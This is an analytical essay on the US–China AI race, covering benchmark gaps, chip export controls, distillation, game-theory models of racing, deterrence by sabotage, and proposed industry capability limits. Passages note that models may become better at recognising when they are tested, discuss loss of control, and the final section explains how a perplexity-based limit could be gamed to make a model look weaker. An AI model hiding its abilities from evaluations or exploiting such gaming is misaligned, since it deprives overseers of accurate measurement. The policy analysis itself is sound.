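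The 2025 AI Index calculated this kind of gap from ratings on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. The zero point of those ratings is arbitrary, so a percentage difference means little. If the leader had a rating of 1,500, a gap of 2.7% would be about 40 points, and people would prefer the leader's answer 56% of the time. The gap looks much larger on the Artificial Analysis index. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on that index and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, which is 28% lower.

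The reaction to Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July shows how much the apparent gap can depend on the test. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) claimed that K3 had "all but erased" the American lead, citing its win over Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena at coding the visible parts of websites. Five days later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found K3 well behind in cyber capabilities. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached between 28 and 29. The evaluators also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. K3 never ran its own code through any of them, while the best American models did so for 20 on average.

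K3 can be far behind at hacking and still be good enough for most customers. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes a test in which seven models built an online coffee shop from the same instructions. Most of the sites worked fully. K3's cost $11.91 to build, and Fable 5's cost $48.99. A lag of several months hardly matters to a customer with a task like this, so Chinese companies can win business without catching up to the most capable models.

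### Compute, money and people

American developers lead Chinese ones by much more in computing power than in model performance. 80,000 Hours puts American computing power for AI at about 16 times China's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about 16 times as much compute as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, and that xAI used nearly 120 times as much for Grok 4, though the figures for the American models are speculative. Yet K2 Thinking, released three months after GPT-5, scored only five points below it on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

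Chinese developers have raised a lot of money recently, though much less than the American leaders. NDTV Profit reported in autumn 2026 that Moonshot had closed a funding round at a valuation of about $50 billion and that DeepSeek was close to completing a $12 billion raise. Anthropic and OpenAI have sought valuations of about a trillion dollars. DeepSeek's $12 billion is less than a tenth of what Anthropic held in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. The largest Chinese technology companies can also spend profits from shopping, games and advertising, so they aren't limited to what they raise from investors.

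Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that neither China's electricity supply nor its many engineers will soon put it ahead of the United States, though people who expect China to overtake often cite one or the other. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but a company needs advanced chips to use that electricity for training models. Of 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

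### Export controls and rented chips

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The US and Dutch governments also stop China from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. China can still make AI chips, but fewer and weaker ones, and it lacks the fast memory they need. 80,000 Hours reports that only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips this year contained Chinese-made memory.

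Chinese companies have found several ways around the controls. They have bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards designed for gaming and design work, which fall just under the legal limits. Smugglers have brought in better chips, in one case under a made-up brand. Most importantly, Chinese companies rent chips abroad. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data, because sending it over the internet could have taken months.

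The American and Chinese governments haven't always treated China's access to chips as their main concern. In January 2026, the United States approved sales to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip that is no longer the company's best. Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it, to protect the Chinese chip industry. If the two governments had cared only about who had the better model the following year, Washington would have refused to sell the chips and Beijing would have wanted its companies to buy them.

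American policy has since become stricter. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for certain overseas data centres that provide large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies. Some operators already doing so must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

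The rule will affect some companies much more than others. Moonshot rents most of its computing power and prefers overseas providers. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, in The Business Times, cites a person familiar with the company who said the usual six months between its major releases could become 12 or more if it lost all overseas access. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then not arrive until around mid-2027. During a six-month delay, the frontier would rise by about seven ECI points at its recent pace. Z.ai and DeepSeek have more of a fallback because they have been working with Huawei to train on Chinese chips. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for learning whether those chips can sustain long training runs.

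Ahmed reports that the gap could grow to nine months, which is plausible for the next generation of models. The controls could have less effect in the longer term, because Chinese companies that can't rent Nvidia's chips have a strong reason to buy Huawei's, and the money would help Huawei improve its chips.

### Published research and distillation

Chinese developers trail American ones by less than their shortage of chips would suggest. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that the difference in computing power alone should put them about 13 months behind, twice the gap it reports.

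Published research accounts for some of the difference. Google published the transformer, the basic design of today's language models, in 2017, and anyone could build on it. DeepSeek has been unusually open about its own methods, including the reinforcement learning behind R1, so ideas also travel from China to the United States. But OpenAI and Anthropic now publish little about training their newest models, so followers have less research to learn from.

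Chinese developers can also learn through distillation, which means sending a rival's stronger model a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this in more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic accepts that distillation is a legitimate method, but objected that the three companies had broken its terms of service and got around its ban on use in China. In September it reported nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges, which it linked to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai.

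Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance, and told a Chinese newspaper in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. Moonshot could still have used distillation at some stage, and both could have helped. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek. When the journal *Nature* reviewed DeepSeek's paper on R1 in 2025, the company said it hadn't trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, but had trained the base model on web pages, some of which contained text written by AI.

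Sixteen million exchanges are a small amount of data for pretraining. If each had 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion, about 0.2% of the 15.5 trillion tokens that Moonshot used to pretrain Kimi K2. They are much more useful in the later stages of training, when a developer needs good examples of how to reason or carry out a long task. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, therefore expects the crackdown on distillation to slow smaller updates first, while the limits on rented chips hold back the large pretraining runs behind new flagships. Both may be slowing Z.ai. Its GLM-5.5, planned for November, is late partly because American safeguards against distillation have improved, according to a source in The Business Times.

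The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that distillation closes roughly half of the gap. This is hard to check, because outsiders don't know how much copied data went into each model, and a developer that had found more efficient methods would also build better models than expected from its chips. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so American companies could prevent rivals from distilling their best models by keeping them for internal use, but they would lose the revenue from selling them.

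### Are both sides after the same thing?

The American government describes its aim as victory. It called its 2025 plan for AI "Winning the Race". *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said the country couldn't have a moratorium without losing its edge over China. The plan is less clear about what would count as winning. It covers better models, data centres, factories and exports of American AI to allies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues for selling chips to China because this would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. His argument makes much more sense if winning means having the most customers than if it means building the first superintelligence.

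China's national plans put more weight on using AI throughout the economy. In August 2025, its cabinet published an "AI Plus" policy that aims to have AI agents and smart devices in use across more than 70% of key areas by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A country could meet those targets with models that trail the frontier by a year. But the government also wants to lead in AI. Its 2017 plan set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and in 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to the development of general AI.

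Some Chinese companies have the same ambitions as OpenAI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in interviews in 2023 and 2024 that the company was aiming for artificial general intelligence rather than quick profits. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that general AI was only a starting point and the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Such statements help companies recruit and raise money, in China as in the United States, so they don't prove that a company has a plan. But Alibaba has also promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years.

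### Is the race partly a product of rhetoric?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, thinks talk of a race helps to create one. In 2018, he and the philosopher Stephen Cave warned that calling AI development a race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing, because it makes cooperation look naive and caution look like defeat. In a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the evidence didn't support the common American claim that China was racing to build superintelligence. If the United States speeds up because it wrongly believes China is racing, China may well decide that it has to race too.

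The United States has raced before against a competitor that was further behind than it feared. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists who had fled the Nazis reasonably feared a German atomic bomb. That fear led to the Manhattan Project. But in 1942 the German army gave up control of its nuclear project after concluding that a bomb wouldn't be ready in time to affect the war, and German physicists never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. In late 1944, Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg that showed how far behind the Germans were. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the Manhattan Project because its original purpose had gone. Almost everyone else stayed, and the United States tested its first bomb two months after Germany surrendered.

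Much the same happened with the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead that Emery-Xu and colleagues use to illustrate the danger of secrecy. In 1958, American intelligence thought the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range missiles by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories produced missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. Satellite photographs disproved it in 1961, but the United States still went on to deploy 1,000 new Minuteman missiles. In both cases, the programme already had its own staff, budget and political supporters by the time better information came.

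American officials know much more about Chinese AI than they knew about Soviet missiles, because anyone can download GLM-5.3 and test it. They are more likely to be wrong about Chinese aims or unreleased models than about what the released models can do. Qian sees a similar problem in Washington, where people told her that a bigger lead would make a slowdown acceptable but couldn't say how big. Unless someone sets a figure, measuring the lead can't show whether it is large enough.

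Rivals can also turn out to be closer than expected. In July 1949, the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the first Soviet test came that August. DeepSeek's R1 surprised many Americans in a similar way. Someone who treats every warning about China as rhetoric could also underestimate how close a rival is.

Plenty of evidence also suggests that Chinese *companies* are racing. NDTV Profit reported that they released 16 models in one month of autumn 2026, led by DeepSeek and Xiaomi, while Amodei was urging the industry to slow down. A count like this includes small models and minor updates, so it is a poor measure of progress at the frontier. But together with the fundraising and the millions of exchanges with Claude, it shows that the industry is working hard to catch up. Chinese companies are competing with one another as well as with American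 ones, and they would continue even if American politicians stopped talking about a race.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is stronger when applied to the Chinese government. A state determined to reach superintelligence first would probably pool its scarce chips for one enormous training run and buy every H200 it could get. Beijing has instead left its chips spread across competing companies and turned down the H200 to help Huawei. Beijing could be patient rather than uninterested, since a country that expects a long contest has good reason to build its own chip industry first.

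## If American developers stopped, would Chinese developers go ahead?

Whatever Beijing intends, Chinese companies would have little commercial reason to stop just because American companies had. Many American officials and executives therefore think a stop would achieve nothing. Their usual argument, "if we don't build it, China will", combines four claims:

1. Chinese developers *can* build a much more capable model without American companies ahead of them.
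2. They *want* to.
3. They *wouldn't stop* if American developers did.
4. China's being first would be *worse* than the added risk of racing.

The argument needs all four, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

### Could Chinese developers do it alone?

If American developers froze their best models at the level of December 2026, a Chinese developer seven months behind would catch up in July 2027. To have a much more capable model, it would then need to gain another 17 ECI points without a leader to follow. That would take until autumn 2028 at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, or until the end of 2029 at half that pace.

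The slower pace may be more realistic. At a summit in Beijing in January 2026, Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher now at Tencent, said Chinese teams are confident they can work out a method within months once somebody has proved it possible. He thought China had too few people willing to work on problems that might have no solution, such as giving models long-term memory, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

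Others at the summit sounded more pessimistic. Justin Lin, who headed Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a Chinese company less than a 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. But he was talking about American companies that keep improving, and they would be much easier to overtake if they stopped. The speakers may also have been lobbying Beijing for permission to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, as one analyst suggested in Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026).

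Chinese developers could also start from a stolen American model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that AI companies can't yet protect their model weights from a determined state. Whoever stole an unreleased model could start well ahead of the best publicly available models.

So the first claim is probably true, but a Chinese developer working alone would probably get there one to two years later than the American trend suggests. Amodei thinks about that much extra time could greatly reduce the risk. Even a stop by American developers alone might therefore be useful, if researchers used the time well and nobody stole the weights.

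### Would they want to, and would they stop?

Every leading Chinese developer wants a model 17 points better than today's, because it would write better software and win more customers. The government's interest in superintelligence is less clear. Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, told a Davos panel that the government's AI Plus plan puts adoption ahead of artificial general intelligence, according to Digital Watch's *China's AI+ Economy*.

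Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026 partly tested the third claim. Two days later Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" served nobody's interests, according to Mint. An editorial in the state-owned China Daily called the proposal "self-serving" and described Amodei, Altman and Musk as a club that had written its rules before announcing the guest list (The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*). Another state newspaper, Global Times, accused Amodei of waging a "silent AI Cold War".

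Beijing's response doesn't show whether China would accept an equal slowdown. Amodei had asked for tighter controls on China's chips in the same essay, so Beijing was responding to a plan that would have kept China behind. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said in Haber.ba's *Nova velika bitka SAD-a i Kine* that China was "definitely not ready" to slow down on terms set by American companies.

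On the same day as the editorial, a Chinese standards body published a new version of the country's AI safety framework, which warned that AI was tending towards recursive self-improvement and that its development might outpace human control. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, told Haber.ba that Amodei and the Chinese government have more in common than people assume.

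Chinese developers were at least as sceptical as the state press. NDTV Profit reported that one engineer who had worked on DeepSeek's V4.1 models rejected pacing because he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. He wasn't speaking for the company, but his objection makes commercial sense. DeepSeek gives its models away, so rules written by companies that sell access could threaten its whole business.

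Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Qi that no company would really slow down and that each wanted the others to, while it kept going. Two American companies have done a little better than that. OpenAI stopped training for short periods, and Anthropic has since postponed pretraining of its next model. But Chinese developers cannot check how much either company gave up.

At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI, said "development is paramount" and that China shouldn't hold back its industry without good reason. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals, according to The Free Press Journal. Gong Ke said at the forum that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation,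 where strict safety rules haven't stopped innovation, and called for mandatory incident reporting.

Gao's exception could be large, because a system that redesigns its successor might well exceed its original limits. This kind of self-improvement is what Amodei most wants to slow. The forum's moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, thinks it has already begun in the industry, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. He also warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. If so, a regulator following Gao's rule would have to step in before anyone could be sure that a model had crossed those limits.

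The panellists were open to working with Washington on safety. Gong suggested Washington and Beijing start by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report to each other. The two governments announced a channel for such reports after the September summit between Xi and Trump, but its status is unclear. The Free Press Journal notes that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng don't appear to have held a follow-up meeting on it at the November APEC summit.

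In 2023 several experts in mainland China and Hong Kong backed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models stronger than GPT-4, according to the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*. The pause would have done little to hold back Chinese developers, because none of them had yet matched GPT-4. A limit set just above today's American models would have a similar effect, since Chinese companies could keep improving for months before they reached it.

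The evidence therefore supports the third claim for cases where American developers stop alone or set the terms. It is much less informative about what China would do if both countries had to stop at the same level.

### A game with two countries

The fourth claim compares two dangers, and a simple game with invented payoffs shows what the comparison depends on. Two countries each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 2.

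If r is the chance that racing causes a disaster that leaves both countries with nothing, every payoff is multiplied by (1 − r) whenever either country races. The table shows what one country gets on average.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back, r = 10% | 3 | 0.9 |
| Race, r = 10% | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Hold back, r = 50% | 3 | 0.5 |
| Race, r = 50% | 2 | 1 |

If the rival races, a country always does better by racing too, because 2(1 − r) is more than 1 − r. If the rival holds back, racing is better only when 4(1 − r) is more than 3, which means r is below 0.25. When r is below 0.25, the game is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. When r is above 0.25, each country prefers to hold back if the other does too, which makes the game a *trust dilemma*.

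How much trust does it take? If the rival holds back with probability p, the average payoffs are:

holding back: 3p + (1 − p)(1 − r)

racing: 4p(1 − r) + 2(1 − p)(1 − r)

Holding back is better when p is more than (1 − r)/(3r). A country therefore has to be about 78% sure that its rival will hold back if r is 0.3, 33% sure if r is 0.5, and 8% sure if r is 0.8.

Two people can therefore agree on everything about China and still want opposite policies. Someone who thinks r is 10% would race even if China were guaranteed to stop, so intelligence about Chinese plans wouldn't change their mind. Someone who thinks r is 50% would stop in return for a fairly unreliable promise that China would too, though intelligence that China planned to go ahead could change their mind.

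How bad a disaster is considered to be matters just as much. In this game a disaster is worth 0, only slightly worse than coming second. If it were worth −16, racing alone would be worth 4 − 20r, and the threshold would fall from 25% to 5%. Evan Hubinger estimates the danger at more than 10%, which could be below the 25% threshold but is well above the 5% one.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, fear that leaders in a race could accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who during the Manhattan Project would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere.

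### What American officials are assuming

Trump seems to put r close to zero. Mint reported that he told Nvidia's Jensen Huang in a September phone call that the United States had to beat China and that the idea of AI taking over was a "hoax". On that view, racing is better whatever China does, so a verified promise from Beijing to stop wouldn't be a reason to slow down.

Bessent's position leaves more room for a deal. According to Qi, he said that AI laboratories should be accountable for what they create but that the country had to stay ahead of China. He had earlier rejected a pause because, he said, China wouldn't join one. If he meant it, evidence that China had stopped should matter to him. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who ruled out a moratorium because of China, also thinks AI companies can regulate themselves, which suggests he isn't very worried about the risks either.

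### How much would being first be worth?

The game's prize of 4 for racing alone is also debatable. If the prize were 6, racing would be the better choice as long as r was below 50%, whatever the rival did. People who want to race often assume that the winner would gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, enough power to dominate every other country.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would do this. An AI several generations ahead might overwhelm a rival, but one a single generation ahead might not, and military strength also depends on how many drones and other weapons a country can build. They start with payoffs much like those above, then lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 and of racing together from 2 to 1. If the rival holds back, racing is then no better than holding back too, so racing is no longer the better choice in every case.

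Their doubt seems reasonable for a model 17 points above today's best. A Chinese company that released one six months before its American rivals would win customers and probably give China better hacking tools, but it is hard to see how China could dominate the world in that time. The fourth claim is stronger if the model could quickly build much better successors, because a short lead might then become a long one. But rapid self-improvement also increases the risk of losing control.

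The claim also concerns only the *added* risk. If China would race anyway, some of the danger exists whatever American developers do. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20% if China races alone. Holding back then has an expected payoff of 0.8. Joining the race has an expected payoff of 2(1 − r), which is less than 0.8 only if joining raises the total risk above 60%. On these payoffs, a country certain that its rival will race should usually race too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case, because they think such certainty is unrealistic and that restraint makes a rival less likely to race.

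### When only the leader pauses

In a more detailed game, a country that is well ahead has a reason to pause even if its rival keeps racing. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that racing to superintelligence carries a 15% chance of catastrophe and that luck helps decide who wins. They set the value of winning safely at 1 and measure the harm from a catastrophe, C, on the same scale.

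If the two rivals are equal, the winner takes everything and luck plays little role, the paper's formulas give three results, depending on C. Below about 1.6, both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

Suppose one country is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader does better by pausing and the follower does better by racing. The follower has little to lose, since it would probably come second anyway. The leader can be careful because it still wins 62% of the time when it pauses and the follower races.

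This result depends on the game's odd rule that a country can pause and still win. Pausing therefore amounts to developing superintelligence slowly with full precautions, which is closer to Amodei's proposal than to a complete stop. The game also ends when somebody wins, although in reality the loser could carry on and cause a catastrophe later. The paper hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which favours a ban.

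### Slowing down behind a lead

Amodei wants democracies to pace their AI development while keeping China as far behind as possible. In his September essay, he urged the United States not to sell China advanced chips, and to stop chip smuggling and unauthorised distillation, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. A bigger lead would give American developers more time for safety work before a Chinese company could pass them. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models and says export controls have protected the American advantage.

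According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Amodei accepts that the size of the lead limits how much democracies can slow down. A seven-month lead equals about 8 ECI points. If American developers halved their pace to 7 points a year and Chinese developers kept gaining 14, the lead would disappear in 14 months. If tighter controls also held Chinese developers to 10 points a year, the lead would last more than two and a half years, so most of the extra time in this plan comes from slowing China down.

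That depends on the American government, which has been reluctant to press China too hard. China can respond by restricting exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones. American data centres also rely on Chinese components. In September, NDTV reported that the Trump administration had held back from sanctions over distillation and from tougher action against smuggling. The administration has since restricted the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, however.

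Amodei eventually wants all countries to coordinate, including China, but his plan makes this harder because China has little reason to join an agreement designed to keep it behind. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will never accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants Washington to threaten to restrict trade to get a deal that binds both sides. Export controls could then be a bargaining chip, but only if American leaders were willing to relax them, and Amodei wants the lead to be "as large as possible".

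### Treating the race as a trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence should oppose the race. Those reasons assume that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage and that other governments understand this. But a rival that expected this advantage would have good reason to attack the project before it succeeded. If the rival's spies can steal the work, the rival keeps up and the leader gains little, but if they can't, the rival may turn to force.

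An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be among the most dangerous things to lose control of. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could use it against their own country's institutions. An American victory over China might therefore end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of why governments might race anyway. Suppose American leaders think building superintelligence has a 10% chance of ending in a loss of control that threatens human survival. They also think there is a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't, and that the result, whether a loss of control or Chinese military dominance, would be just as bad. Racing then looks less risky. But if an agreement cut the chance that China would build it from 20% to 5%, holding back would be safer. This is why Katzke and Futerman think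 the two countries face a trust dilemma.

However, Katzke and Futerman's argument applies only to people who share its assumptions. A government that wants better AI for its factories and armed forces can support the next model without expecting to dominate anyone, and they accept that seeking a general technological lead isn't the same as racing to superintelligence. The race is a trust dilemma only if leaders on both sides believe in the danger. If Trump really thinks the risk is a hoax, he will still see the race as a prisoner's dilemma.

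### Deterring a bid for dominance

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a voluntary halt would fail because armed forces want the same hacking and autonomous abilities that would motivate it. They also reject an American project to build superintelligence first, since China could see the site from space and wouldn't wait for it to succeed. Instead they would rely on *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, in which each country threatens to sabotage any rival project that looks like an attempt at domination.

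The sabotage could start with spying and move on to secretly corrupting a training run. If that failed, a country could openly hack a data centre's cooling or power systems and, as a last resort, bomb the building. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that defence would be too difficult. A huge data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total. They want governments to make their threats clear in advance, put data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial service by mistake.

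Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence might delay dangerous projects but would weaken as developers learned to train strong models on less hardware. If AI also made data centres very hard to hack, missiles might be the only credible threat left. A country could then bomb the wrong site because it had misread what was happening there. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, an October 2026 paper, warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war, and threats against data centres would add to that danger.

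Ordinary progress is also hard to deter. A model 17 points above today's best could be a better coding product or a step towards superintelligence, and the training run might look much the same from outside either way. Attacking every large training run would mean constant conflict. But if governments waited for clear evidence of a bid for dominance, developers could build several much more capable models first.

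### Do followers slow down when the leader does?

Chinese developers would probably slow down somewhat if American ones stopped, even if they didn't choose to. They would run out of stronger models to distil and, as Yao's comments suggest, have fewer proven ideas to copy. How much they slowed would depend on what American companies kept doing in private. If a company kept training and announced a striking result, such as a proof by an unreleased model, rivals would learn that the result was possible even though they couldn't use the model.

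Chinese developers might also feel less pressure to hurry, because the American lead would no longer be growing. But the chance to take first place could make them hurry more. In the experiments and models of AI races, players who are behind but within reach of the lead often take the most risk, and a long American pause would put several Chinese companies in that position.

The pauses of 2026 were too short to show which effect is larger. The release of 16 Chinese models that autumn doesn't show this either, because most of them must have been in development before Amodei wrote his essay. American companies were also still releasing models, so Chinese companies had no real stop to respond to.

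When one country has cut its weapons first, its rival has sometimes gone ahead and sometimes made cuts too. In November 1969, President Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union. The Soviet government signed a treaty banning them in 1972, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In September 1991, President Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, again without a treaty. Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later.

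In the 1970s, Soviet leaders thought they could gain an advantage in secret and didn't expect their own programme to hurt them. By 1991 the Soviet Union was falling apart, and its leaders had their own reasons to fear losing control of the nuclear weapons scattered across the republics. Chinese leaders would be more likely to follow an American pause if they feared losing control of their own models. The new safety framework shows that some Chinese officials take that risk seriously, but Gao's "development is paramount" suggests that the fear isn't yet strong enough to make China stop.

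## Could rivals agree on a limit and keep to it?

Even if the Chinese government wouldn't copy an American pause, it might accept a limit that bound both countries, and rival companies might do the same. Such an agreement needs a limit that everyone can measure, a condition for going past it, a way to verify compliance, and a penalty for cheating. It also needs enough participants that an outsider can't take the lead. Every arrangement under discussion lacks several of these.

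| Arrangement | Limit | Condition for passing it | Verification | Penalty | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki's common limits | No number yet | One example | None yet | None | OpenAI, with some support from Microsoft |
| Embedded evaluators | None | None | Good, if they get full access | Bad publicity | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Caps on compute | An amount of compute | Not settled | Partly possible today | Would need a law | None |
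| White House accord | None | None | Outside auditors | None in the accord | Six American companies |
| US-China dialogue | None | None | None | None | Both governments |

### Pachocki's common limits

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers agree on capability limits based on log-perplexity (a model's average error in predicting text) and other measurements. Each developer would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. Sam Altman backed the idea, according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*.

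Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" to appear from about 0.68 to 0.70. He extrapolates this range from OpenAI's own models, which became far better at hacking and mathematics after they passed 0.8. He thinks developers may not be testing for whatever abilities appear in the range, and he expects models there to be harder to audit and better at recognising when they are being tested. In his post, published by OpenAI, he therefore asks developers to agree on how to evaluate these models before anyone first uses one, and on how to look for flaws in each model's safety case, the argument that it is safe enough to use.

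But Pachocki doesn't propose 0.70, or any other number, as the first limit. His only example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that he doesn't specify how anyone would measure the milestone or who would verify it.

A good limit would be hard to choose. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of stopping AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart, according to thezvi. A limit of 0.74 might block a model no more dangerous than today's, and a limit of 0.70 might allow a dangerous one. A limit would also leave some companies more room than others. The lowest figure Pachocki gives for an existing model is about 0.76, so a limit of 0.70 would leave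 OpenAI about 0.06 to go and Microsoft, at 0.819, about twice that.

### Making the scores comparable

A shared limit on log-perplexity would be unfair if companies compared their current figures. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, so Anthropic's models would appear closer to any fixed limit than equally good models from OpenAI. OpenAI staff replied that they weren't making a specific proposal yet and that adjusting for the difference would be easy. Davidmanheim thought a company seeking a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave its rivals to explain why the rule was unfair to them.

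The usual adjustment, which Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman also suggests, is to report *bits per byte*:

bits per byte = log-perplexity × tokens / (bytes × ln 2)

Suppose one company's tokens average four bytes and its model has a log-perplexity of 0.76, which is 0.27 bits per byte. A rival's tokens average three bytes, and its model has a log-perplexity of 0.60. That looks far better and would be well past Pachocki's window, but the rival's model is slightly worse, at 0.29 bits per byte.

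Companies can compare their models' bits per byte only if they test them on the same text. OpenAI uses its own internal code, and Pachocki notes that how well older models such as GPT-2 predict code is a poor guide to their general abilities, because of their training data. A fair test set would have to cover many subjects and stay secret, since a company could otherwise train on it. An outside body could hold the set and regularly replace it with newly written text.

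Microsoft has come closest to showing that a comparison can work. Suleyman promised to keep publishing its pretraining progress on a common test set. But Microsoft's position is unusual because it shares OpenAI's tokenizer and test data and owns a large stake in the company. According to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*, Suleyman told employees in October that Microsoft had already compared the models "privately and confidentially". Google and Anthropic have no such relationship with OpenAI, and Suleyman accepts that other companies will need different test sets.

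Anthropic hadn't published its own figures by early December. The commentator thezvi suggests that securities law may be one reason, because Anthropic is in a quiet period until 14 December after its stock-market debut, and investors could ask why a newly published number wasn't in the prospectus. Nathan Calvin, another commentator, suspects that METR's unredacted report on Anthropic already contains the figures.

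### Cheating, and gains the score misses

Companies could also make a model look weaker than it is. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that perplexity doesn't always favour the more accurate of two models, because a model that grows more confident also has to become more accurate to get a better score. A few very confident mistakes can make the average much worse. Suppose a company's model has a log-perplexity of 0.68, and engineers make it give the correct token a probability of one in a million once every 200 tokens. Those tokens add about 0.07 (13.8/200), so the model scores about 0.75 and appears well short of Pachocki's window. The engineers can undo this change after the test.

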